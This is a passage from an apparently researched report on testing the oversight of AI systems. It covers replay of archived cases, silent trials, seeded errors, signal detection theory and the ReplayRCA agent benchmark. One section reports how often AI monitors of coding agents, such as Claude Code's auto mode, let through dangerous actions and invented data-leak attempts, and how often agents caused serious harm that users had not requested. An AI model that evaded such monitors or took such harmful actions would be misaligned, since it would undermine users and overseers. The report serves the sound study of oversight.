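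Archives also leave out cases. The Google system could not process 8.7% of the women in the Warren study, mostly because they had implants or because their files did not contain exactly four images. A service would still need two people to read those mammograms, which reduces the saving in readings from 50% to 46%. Kelly and colleagues left out most women who had no later screening result because they could not confirm that those women were healthy. They acknowledge that this may have removed women whose circumstances made it hard to attend regularly. The replay therefore provides little evidence of how the AI performs for those women.

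The mix of cases can even determine whether the AI or the human readers score better. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, drew up recommendations for such tests after replaying the mammograms of 26,000 women. They point out that an archive with too many interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, favours the AI because human readers by definition missed them, while one with too many cancers found at screening favours the humans. An archive assembled from whichever records are complete could be biased in either direction.

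The old decisions also shaped the outcomes, which is the problem of selective labels again. A woman has a biopsy only if somebody recalls her. If the AI alone would have recalled her, researchers learn whether it was right only if a cancer shows up later and someone records it. In the full ten-year archive used by Sharma and colleagues, interval cancers made up 0.14% of cases. In the 2015 cases, where follow-up was more complete, they made up 0.20%. Some of the cancers that could have vindicated the AI were evidently missing from the larger set. At least a tumour tends to reveal itself eventually, unlike the missing outcomes in bail cases. (A later section covers weighting methods that try to correct for missing outcomes.)

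Finally, archives become outdated. Kelly and colleagues used records from around 2016 to choose the threshold score at which the AI would recommend recall. When they ran the system on new patients in late 2023, without acting on its output, it recommended recall for 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other. The human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer X-ray machines were part of the reason, and the human readers had also become more selective. The researchers had to change the threshold after about two weeks. If the AI had been making real recall decisions, the services would have had many unnecessary arbitrations.

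### Simulating a whole pathway

Replay normally treats each case separately, as if staff had time for all of them. Suppose a new fraud model flags 110 benefit requests a day and officials can review 100. A case-by-case replay would produce the usual error rates but would not show the backlog, which would grow by 10 files a day and reach 200 after 20 working days. A claimant flagged at that point would wait two days before anyone opened the file.

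A *pathway simulation* models these delays. In the most common version, discrete-event simulation, a program generates arriving patients or claimants and moves each one from step to step, making them wait whenever the staff or beds they need are busy. Researchers set the arrival rates, the staffing, the AI's accuracy and the chance that staff follow its advice, and can then change one of these and rerun the simulation.

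Few researchers do this. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lam, 2026) found 886 studies that developed or evaluated decision-support software for clinicians, and fewer than 3% of them simulated the care pathway. Only 21 studies met the review's criteria. The literature search dates from May 2023, so the count misses recent work, but such simulations would still be rare unless a great many have been done since.

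The 21 simulations also model staff poorly. Only five included anything about how staff work, such as how quickly radiologists read images or how likely doctors were to see an alert and act on it. None measured effects on staff, such as burnout. A simulation that assumes every doctor follows every alert tests only the AI and the queues.

When nobody knows how overseers will behave, researchers can still vary their assumptions, such as the 80% correction rate in Chohlas-Wood's simulation of food benefits. In the first section's example of 100 AI errors in 1,000 cases, an overseer who wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs still reduces the number of errors as long as the catch rate is above 45%. An agency confident that its overseers will exceed 45% can conclude that they help without knowing whether the true rate is 60% or 80%. An agency that is unsure should measure the catch rate next.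 At least 11 of the 21 simulations in Lam's review tested their assumptions in a similar way.

### Software tasks, where the world can be rerun

When an AI agent works entirely inside a computer system, software engineers can restore the system to an earlier state, try a different decision, and observe the outcome as the agent continues from there. A court cannot observe what would have happened if it had decided differently, because it cannot return a defendant to the time of the arrest.

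*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests oversight this way. AI agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. When an agent fails a task, a second AI model studies the run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The test software restores the shop to its state just before that step, checking that every earlier response matches the original exactly. It then carries out the replacement action and lets the same agent finish alone.

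An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, so Canale and Soulis also run a placebo in which the agent's original action is repeated at the same step. They do each version five times and calculate

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo

The placebo, restarting failed runs at a random step with no correction, led to success 27.7% of the time. Without it, a model that contributed nothing would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

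In one task, an agent handled a late delivery and then sent the customer a faulty email. Seven of the 13 models tested replaced the email with one that let the agent succeed in all five runs. The agent had succeeded in one of five after the placebo, so these models scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five runs, although it had succeeded in three of five after the placebo, so that model scored −60.

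In a live version of the test, a supervising model watches a recorded run unfold and sees each irreversible action, such as a refund, before the agent takes it. The supervisor may replace one action per run and isn't told whether the run is heading for failure. It sees 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 control runs that were heading for success. The control runs show how often it intervenes needlessly.

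Four models took both versions of the test. Three scored about the same on each, within the margin of error. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at repairing failures afterwards, scoring +45.2 points, but scored only +30.6 live on the same 62 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 5 to 23 points. GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so a test that counted only whether it intervened would have given it a perfect catch rate. But it tended to intervene early and make the agent look something up, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

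These supervisors are AI models, so the scores don't apply to people. The full method doesn't either, because a person can't judge the same run five times without remembering it. A human version would need a different group of people for the placebo. The results are also narrow because they come from one simulated shop, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

The result is still a reason to be careful about hindsight when testing people. Agencies often assess reviewers by having them go through closed files that everyone knows went wrong. Finding the mistake in such a file is a different task from noticing that a live case should be stopped when nobody has flagged it. A result from one AI model out of four is weak evidence that people can have one skill without the other, but it is enough to justify testing the two separately.

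### Recorded traffic at AI companies

AI companies also replay their users' recorded sessions, partly to predict how a new model will behave. The method in OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* removes the old model's reply from recent conversations and has the new model write another. OpenAI tried it on four models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, one of the four, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when the rate of some kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time.

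Companies use replay to test automatic overseers as well. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each risky command. In its "auto mode", a second AI model approves or blocks most of these commands instead. When the overseer is a program, a replay can produce its actual response, so nobody has to fill in a human step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

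| Test cases | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' recorded commands | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless commands blocked |
| Recorded dangerous actions | 52 | 17% let through |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% let through |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to real use and also the least certain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the archive. The filter may well miss a larger share of those.

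OpenAI reports that its similar tool, Auto-review, approves around 99% of the actions it examines. To see whether the tool was too strict, OpenAI compared its decisions with users' approvals in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. Users' approvals are a doubtful standard, because Anthropic found that its users accept 93% of requests and suspects that many have stopped reading them. For the safety test, OpenAI added invented dangerous actions, because real traffic contains too few.

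Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a review in which an AI model graded the harm in recorded sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Both rates apply only to flagged sessions. The modes also weren't assigned at random, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the comparison is weaker evidence for auto mode's filter than it looks.

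### The ethics of reusing old cases

Replay exposes nobody to an untested decision, which is a strong reason to do it before anything riskier. But it uses people's records for a purpose they may never have heard of. The women in the British and Hungarian archives had mammograms to find out whether they had cancer, and Sharma and colleagues later used their records to help a company test a product. Asking all 177,882 women for new consent would have been impractical, so the researchers instead removed identifying details and obtained approval from ethics bodies in both countries. Some evidence suggests that few women would have objected. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI on new patients, they let women opt out, and 43 did so in a study of nearly 11,000 cases, though some of the others may not have noticed that they had a choice.

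Relying on volunteers respects people's wishes but can distort the results. Anthropic's review of flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to share data. OpenAI has tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users chose to share, but cautions that such chats may not represent more sensitive uses. Privacy also limits who can check the work. Companies usually cannot give real conversations to outside researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the company selling the product is often the only one that can run the best version of the test.

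A replay may find claimants whom an agency wrongly refused. If removing names leaves the researchers unable to identify these claimants, the agency cannot pay them. An agency that replays its own files should decide beforehand what it will do about the old mistakes it finds.

The most serious problem is treating the old decisions as the correct answers. Suppose officials handled 1,000 requests and wrongly refused 50 honest claimants, most of them from one poor neighbourhood. In a replay, an AI that copies every decision will score 100%, while one that would have paid the 50 and otherwise agreed with the officials will score 95%, so the agency may reject the second as less accurate. DWP's fairness assessment has the same weakness because it also takes officials' refusals as correct. Correcting the record with successful appeals would help, but only for claimants who knew they could appeal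 and had the time.

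## Giving real overseers recorded or invented cases

In a replay, researchers have to fill in the overseers' decisions. To get actual decisions, they can give real overseers cases whose outcomes those decisions can no longer affect, as Warren and colleagues did with their arbiters.

The format varies with the job. In *reader studies*, doctors interpret stored scans. For decisions made from a file, such as benefit claims, researchers often use *vignettes*, written descriptions of real or invented people. Simulators suit jobs where timing matters, such as that of a safety driver, who can fail to brake for a simulated pedestrian without hurting anyone. Actors can play patients, as they already do in medical exams.

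These tests take more resources than replay because skilled people have to spend hours on them. An agency may prefer a checklist that asks whether reviewers have had training, enough time and the power to override. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the choice between checklists and experiments as a key difficulty in enforcing the EU's AI Act. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings.

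### Building a test

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know how many of its AI's errors officials catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. It needs cases whose right answers were established independently of officials' earlier decisions, for example by a full investigation.

Such a test also needs enough AI errors, and naturally occurring ones may be too rare. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians edited discharge notes that an AI had drafted. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The catch rate was therefore 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to almost 100%, and all six responses concern the same mistake.

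Researchers therefore plant *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed among correct outputs. These should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because some kinds are harder to notice than others. The audit of discharge notes found six omissions alongside the one invention. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in health care, omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to spot because they have to notice that something is missing. Suppose physicians catch 90% of inventions and 40% of omissions. A test seeded only with inventions would give a catch rate of 90%, but if the AI makes six omissions for every invention, physicians would catch only 47% of these errors in practice.

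The agency then assigns the AI's output at random. Some officials see a given request with a correct output, some see it with a seeded error, and some see it with no output, which shows how they would decide unaided. In a *crossover* design, the same people judge the same cases with and without the AI, preferably far enough apart that they have forgotten the details.

Researchers can also vary when overseers see the AI's output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants and showed them a supposed AI system's assessment either before or after they gave their own. Incorrect assessments affected people's judgments, particularly when they saw them first. An agency could run the same comparison to decide whether its officials should commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

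Even a fairly large test may not show whether the overseers help. In the first section's example, the AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and overseers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly override 5% of the correct outputs. A test with 100 seeded errors and 900 correct outputs would, on average, end with 85 errors, with a margin of about 16 either way. That is not quite enough to show that the overseers improve on the AI's 100. The margin also ignores differences between overseers, so ten officials judging 100 cases each would give better evidence than two judging 500 each.

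### How overseers performed

In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, doctors missed many severe cases even though the AI correctly flagged every one. Five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. On their own, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. With the AI's help, they read faster and more consistently, but the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of the errors involved patients whose pressure readings were lower than is typical for severe disease, and these errors persisted with the AI's help.

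This is a test of wrongful overrides. The cardiologists couldn't have known that the AI would be right about every severe case, so some scepticism was reasonable, but their scepticism meant that patients with severe disease would have gone undiagnosed. The test can't show whether the cardiologists would have caught a severe case that the AI missed, because the AI missed none. The researchers would have had to include some misses deliberately to test that.

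In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave predictions with many errors to 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, who had to estimate how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with details such as family background and favourite subject, and chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected almost identical predictions from the two sources and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit the prediction they received, while the other could adjust it first.

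Participants who could not adjust the model's prediction chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model more often, by 7 percentage points, and were more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust predictions that were far off than ones that were nearly right, and they tended to change the bad ones by less.

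The result is a warning for any agency that plans to rely on reviewers to stop the worst mistakes. However, the participants saw only the same few facts as the model and got no feedback on their accuracy. The model's largest errors probably involved students who had done surprisingly well or badly for their profile, and nothing in the profile would have revealed this. A caseworker who can telephone the claimant has a better chance of catching such errors. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the two researchers likewise expect the result to depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to information.

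In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used experts as overseers. They built a chatbot called g-AMIE that interviews a patient by text without giving medical advice, then drafts a case note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician reviews and edits the drafts, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

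Actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing which had come from the AI, and were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Other physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the edits.

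| Who drafted the note | Message accepted, with or without edits | Edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 56 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 56 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Early-career physician | 48 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnosis worse in 13 cases, more than three times as many as they improved. This was partly because its drafts were better to begin with, which left less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. Vedadi and colleagues add that the reviewers and the raters may have had different ideas of what a note was for, since some reviewers edited with billing or the next doctor in mind. The physicians were good at removing details the AI had made up, however, and their edits tended to improve its follow-up plans.

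The test also differed from the real job in ways that could have affected the result. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly, which a doctor in a clinic would normally have. They also had no training in the task. They did not know which drafts came from the AI, so the study could not measure how they would treat a draft they knew a machine had written. Hiding the source makes the comparison between the AI and the clinicians fairer, but it removes one of the main causes of automation bias.

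### Sensitivity and threshold

Overseers' catch rate in one of these tests may differ from their rate on the job, even if they are equally skilled in both. *Signal detection theory*, a standard psychological model of how people detect what they are looking for, helps explain why. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

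In the model, each output gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks, which we can place on a scale. Correct outputs average 0 on this scale and wrong outputs average a higher number, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Both kinds vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The overseer steps in whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, k. Then

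catch rate = Φ(d′ − k)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When there are only two possible decisions, the false-alarm rate is the same as the wrongful-override rate.

The number d′, called *sensitivity*, measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold measures how much suspicion it takes to make them act. Suppose d′ is 2. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at k = 1, and an overseer who uses it catches 84% of errors and raises false alarms on 16% of correct outputs. If the same overseer becomes one unit stricter about stepping in, at k = 2, they catch only 50% of errors, with false alarms on 2.3%. Anyone who looked only at the catch rate would think that the overseer had become much less skilled. (For comparison, the experts in the *EduPanel* test, who could tell a planted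 error from a sound score 77% of the time, had a d′ of about 1.)

Overseers have a good reason to change their threshold when errors become rarer. The table compares the results for an overseer with a d′ of 2 when the AI errs in 500 of 1,000 cases, a rate many tests use, and when it errs in only 20.

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Final errors if the AI makes 500 | Final errors if the AI makes 20 |
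|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 159 | 159 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 261 | 32 |
| 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 415 | 18 |

If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold that leaves the fewest final errors is

k = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

which gives 1 when half the outputs are wrong and 2.95 when 2% are. So an overseer who catches 84% of errors in the test may catch 17% on the job without being lazy or inattentive. Stepping in more often would produce more errors in total. The agency may still want more interventions if missed errors do more damage than false alarms. If it considers a missed error ten times as bad, for example, the best threshold is about 1.8, which catches 58%.

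The theory also provides a rough way to estimate from test results how many errors officials catch on the job. Suppose officials score a d′ of 2 in the test, the AI errs in about 2% of live cases, and officials override 3.2% of its outputs. Only a threshold of about 2 would produce that override rate, so the officials are probably catching about half of the errors. This calculation assumes that they distinguish right from wrong outputs as well on a busy afternoon as they did in the test.

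### When errors are rare

In North American breast screening, there are three or four cancers for every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas a standard laboratory search task has a target in half the images. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured how this difference affects practising radiologists. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

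| | In normal work (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in normal work. In the laboratory, all six of them found the same 7 of those 15, and at least one of them found each of the other 8.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of cancer, which made the radiologists less willing to call an ambiguous mark suspicious and quicker to stop looking. A stricter threshold may not be the whole explanation, because the rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the laboratory. With d′ fixed at 1.8, radiologists who flagged 20% of normal mammograms would have missed only about 17% of the cancers. Interruptions, hurried searching or chance might account for the rest. Chance is possible because the 20% comes from only 50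 mammograms. If the true figure were 11%, which is within the margin of error, a stricter threshold would explain nearly all of the difference.

The comparison also changed both the setting, from real patients to an obvious experiment, and the frequency of cancer, from rare to common. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that motivation, at least, should have been higher with patients who seemed real. They also cite laboratory work that changed only the share of abnormal cases. Readers could still separate normal from abnormal images equally well, but their confidence ratings changed as expected if their threshold had shifted.

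The radiologists were looking for cancers rather than for an AI's mistakes, but the same effect should apply to anyone who watches for something rare. Overseers of a good AI system do this too, and their thresholds for flagging an error will probably get stricter as the system improves. A test in which half the outputs are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors that overseers catch at work.

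### The clinic and the laboratory

Researchers have also compared doctors' decisions in the clinic with their decisions on the same cases in a test, with conflicting results. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists re-read mammograms they had originally read at work. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic. Their performance had also varied less there, so the laboratory exaggerated the differences between them. An agency that used such a test to decide which staff to retrain could be acting on differences that barely exist in daily work.

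Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between readers' decisions in tests and in clinical work. Ten Australian readers each re-read 200 of their own past cases. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, agreement with their original decisions was 0.72 when they were tested in their usual clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory. Even when another group read one set of cases twice under identical test conditions, the agreement between each reader's two readings was 0.77. Removing the women's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use for comparison, lowered agreement with the original decisions to 0.69. A test should therefore give overseers the information they would have at work.

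In this study the readers tended to do better in the test than in the clinic, the opposite of the earlier result. They seemed to find more cancers in the test, though the difference was not statistically significant. Soh and colleagues suggest that the 2008 result may have occurred because the radiologists had computer-aided detection software in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

The choice of cases may explain part of the improvement in the Australian study. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had originally found and ten that the reader had missed. Suppose a reader finds 850 of 1,000 cancers, and on a second reading finds 60 of the missed ones but misses 60 of those found before, so the overall detection rate stays the same. In a set with ten of each, that reader would find about 4 of the missed cancers and lose fewer than 1 of the others, raising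 the score from 10 out of 20 to about 13. The repeat-reading group could not reveal this effect, because its members re-read cases chosen for someone else's mistakes.

Where a test takes place probably has little effect on performance. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test sets at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no significant difference in overall performance. In both places, though, the radiologists knew they were taking a test.

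These studies are small and disagree even about the direction of the bias, so an agency can't predict performance at work by subtracting a few points from a test score. Comparing two arrangements in the same test is safer, since both groups of overseers know that nothing is at stake. The comparison can still be wrong if the artificial setting affects one arrangement more than the other. For example, an alert that repeats the AI's warning might help people who are reading carefully for a test but irritate people who see it 200 times a day.

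### Planting errors in live work

Airports avoid some of these problems by testing security screeners while they work. With *threat image projection*, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat, and the system records a hit or a miss, then shows the screener the result. Without these tests, screeners would rarely learn how well they were doing, because real bombs almost never turn up.

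Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report a hit rate of 88% at the European airport they studied. They also had 51 screeners rate how realistic the fake threats looked in 600 of the images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat was oddly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. Most of these images showed threats projected onto loose items in a tray, where 65% of images had one of these problems, compared with 8% for threats inside bags.

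Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. But the unrealistic images alone can't explain a large gap. Even if screeners caught all of them, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the others. A bigger worry may be that a real attacker would hide a weapon better than the weapons in the library's images are hidden. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well on a separate certification test.

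Testers need a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate. Airports can estimate false alarms from ordinary bags, nearly all of which are harmless. But an agency that seeds errors into its officials' work often doesn't know which of the AI's real outputs were correct, so it would have to investigate a random sample of overrides to find out how many were false alarms.

Seeded errors also change the behaviour they measure. They make threats more common, which should lower the overseer's threshold for flagging a case, and this is one reason airports use them. But overseers can flag more cases without getting better at telling real threats from harmless ones. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a similar idea for mammograms in two laboratory experiments. Adding known test cases shifted people's threshold, but they found no convincing evidence of higher sensitivity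 than with the double screening that Australia already uses. If only the threshold changes, the extra catches come with extra false alarms, and officials stop more innocent people's bags or delay their benefit payments.

An agency therefore has to decide whether it is measuring its usual arrangement or creating a new one. If it plans to seed errors permanently, the measured catch rate describes the arrangement it will have. If it seeds heavily for a month and then stops, the rate will probably be too high for the months that follow. The mammogram study avoided this by adding cases so slowly that each radiologist saw about eight in nine months, but this meant the researchers could measure only the whole group's performance, not any one radiologist's.

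### Deceiving overseers

Seeding live work with fake cases requires some deception, because overseers who knew which cases were fake would treat them differently, but they can still know that fake cases exist. All 14 radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. That seems a fair compromise, and it suggests that telling overseers to expect some fake cases doesn't ruin the test. Secretly testing staff who haven't agreed to it is harder to justify, and if they find out, they may start to treat every odd case as a trick by management.

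The deception matters more when jobs depend on the score. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. Suppose the minimum were 80% and the airport judged each screener on 50 images. Even if every screener had a true hit rate of 88%, about 3% would fall below the minimum by chance. An employer can reduce such mistakes by waiting for more images or giving a second test before acting.

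Affected people need protection too, even when the test is of their overseers. The mammogram study used fictitious names and identity numbers, and blocked official results for the inserted cases. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned then that the case was a test, so nobody tried to call in a fictitious patient. Airports likewise need to tell a screener that a projected bomb is a test before the screener evacuates the terminal.

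Fake cases also take up time that overseers would otherwise spend on real ones. If an official reviews 100 benefit requests a day and 2 of them are fake, 2 real claimants wait longer each day unless the agency pays for extra hours. The delay may be acceptable for a benefit advance, but not in an emergency department, where a doctor could be studying an invented patient while a real one deteriorates.

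Agencies can seed an error by inventing a case or by changing the AI's output on a real one. The second method is more realistic but much more dangerous. If an agency changes "pay" to "refuse" on an honest claimant's request and the official misses the error, the claimant loses the rent money unless someone steps in. The agency would have to hold every such decision until it had restored the correct output and an official had reviewed the request again. If the claimant is invented, nobody loses rent money when an official misses the error.

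## Shadow mode, or running the arrangement live without acting on it

Recorded and invented cases are safe for affected people because nobody carries out the overseers' decisions. Shadow mode offers similar protection with live cases. The AI system runs on the cases of current patients or claimants, but the people who make the decisions never see its output and work as before. Medical researchers often call this a *silent trial*.

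Researchers at Stanford ran 12 AI models this way, each predicting the result of a laboratory test. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the software they used. When a clinician clicks a particular button in the hospital's records system, the software fetches the patient's current data and runs the model in the background. It stores the prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the data the model used. Later it looks up what happened, so that the researchers can compare predictions with outcomes. For a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, for example, it checks the record after 30 days.

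The time stamp shows that the prediction came first. A replay can accidentally include information from after the decision, but a live system can't, because that information doesn't exist yet. Hindsight can also affect which cases a replay includes. Researchers might leave out patients who later moved to another hospital, but a model in shadow mode has to score those patients because nobody knows yet who will move. Corbin and colleagues found that the models' live performance differed from estimates based on past records. They recommend using the live figures, where possible, for the final decision to deploy a model.

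Outcomes can take a long time to become known. A laboratory result may arrive within hours, but a British screening service may not learn that it missed a cancer until the woman returns for her next mammogram three years later. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. This is quicker, but the weaker the correlation, the less informative the measurement.

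Shadow mode is also common outside medicine. Air traffic control engineers give new tools live radar and flight data while controllers keep using the existing system. In 2016 Tesla said that its new cars would run self-driving software in shadow mode, recording what it would have done while a person drove. Such a record shows where the software would have braked and the driver didn't, but not what would have happened if the car had braked. Software engineers use shadow runs to check upgrades. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested new versions of a simulated robot's skills and found that shadow runs revealed faults that isolated tests had missed.

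The simplest form of shadow mode runs the AI alone. An agency can also add a second team of overseers, who see the AI's output and record decisions that nobody carries out. Or it can add a safety net, in which a person reviews again any decision the AI disagrees with and may change it.

### The Toronto kidney model

In infants with hydronephrosis, one or both kidneys swell because urine doesn't drain properly. Some recover on their own and others need surgery. Doctors typically repeat ultrasound scans every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve catheters and radioactive tracers. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built an AI model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

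The model did well on a random fifth of the original records. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020. Doctors treated these children as usual without seeing the model's predictions, which a separate research team recorded.

The main measure was the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags against the share of unobstructed kidneys that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

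| Test | AUC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial (523 kidney scans) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, with the image files also converted | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial (711 kidney scans), after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

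In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. Its AUC was 0.50, and both ends of the confidence interval also rounded to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave almost every scan the same score.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks compared with 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones, up from 36%. The original images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Kwong and colleagues list all three as problems they corrected, but their experiments suggest that the file differences were almost entirely responsible. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the body raised the AUC only to 0.51. When they also saved the new images as JPEGs, it rose to 0.85. With the converted images but without age or side, it was 0.84.

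Replaying the original records could not have revealed this fault, because those images were all in the old format. Doctors would probably have noticed quickly if the model had flagged every infant in the clinic. A fall to 0.75 would have been harder to notice, and might have done more harm before anyone caught it.

The 0.85 is slightly inflated because the team had used the same scans to find the fault. The second silent trial used new scans, so its AUC of 0.91 is better evidence. But a model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. At the chosen threshold, this one flagged about 73 of the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys and about 293 of the 636 others, so four out of five flags were wrong.

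Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups of children. It flagged all six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, but with so few scans, the true catch rate could be as low as 54%, even if the scans were independent. The trial also defined an obstructed kidney as one that surgeons eventually operated on, so it could not show that the model was right when it disagreed with them.

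### What a silent trial cannot measure

Most silent trials focus on the AI. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which Tikhomirov and colleagues published in *Nature Health* in 2026, searched for studies from 2015 to 2025. According to the preprint, the search found 891 articles, 75 of which met the review's criteria. The great majority of those 75 reported technical measures such as the AUC. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against what clinicians found at the time, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the systems.

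No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov says that some used measures with no clinical value. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step before hospitals adopt AI. She leads CANAIRI, an international project developing guidance for these trials. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduces the project and argues that silent trials can test much more than accuracy. A hospital can use a silent trial to choose the threshold for an alert, check that the software fits its routines, and compare results across local groups of patients.

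A silent trial can count the AI's errors, but even a thorough one can't measure the catch rate or the wrongful-override rate, because staff can't respond to output they don't see.

In the second Toronto trial, the model raised 293 false alarms. Doctors would pursue about 29 of them if they dismissed 90%, and about 147 if they dismissed half, but the silent trial's results would be the same in both cases.

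In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compare an AI model to a drug, which helps or harms depending on dose, schedule and patient. They argue that hospitals should evaluate a model together with the practices around it. Their examples include Sepsis Watch, a system that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. It depended heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond to its warnings. In a silent trial, the nurses would have had no warnings to pass on.

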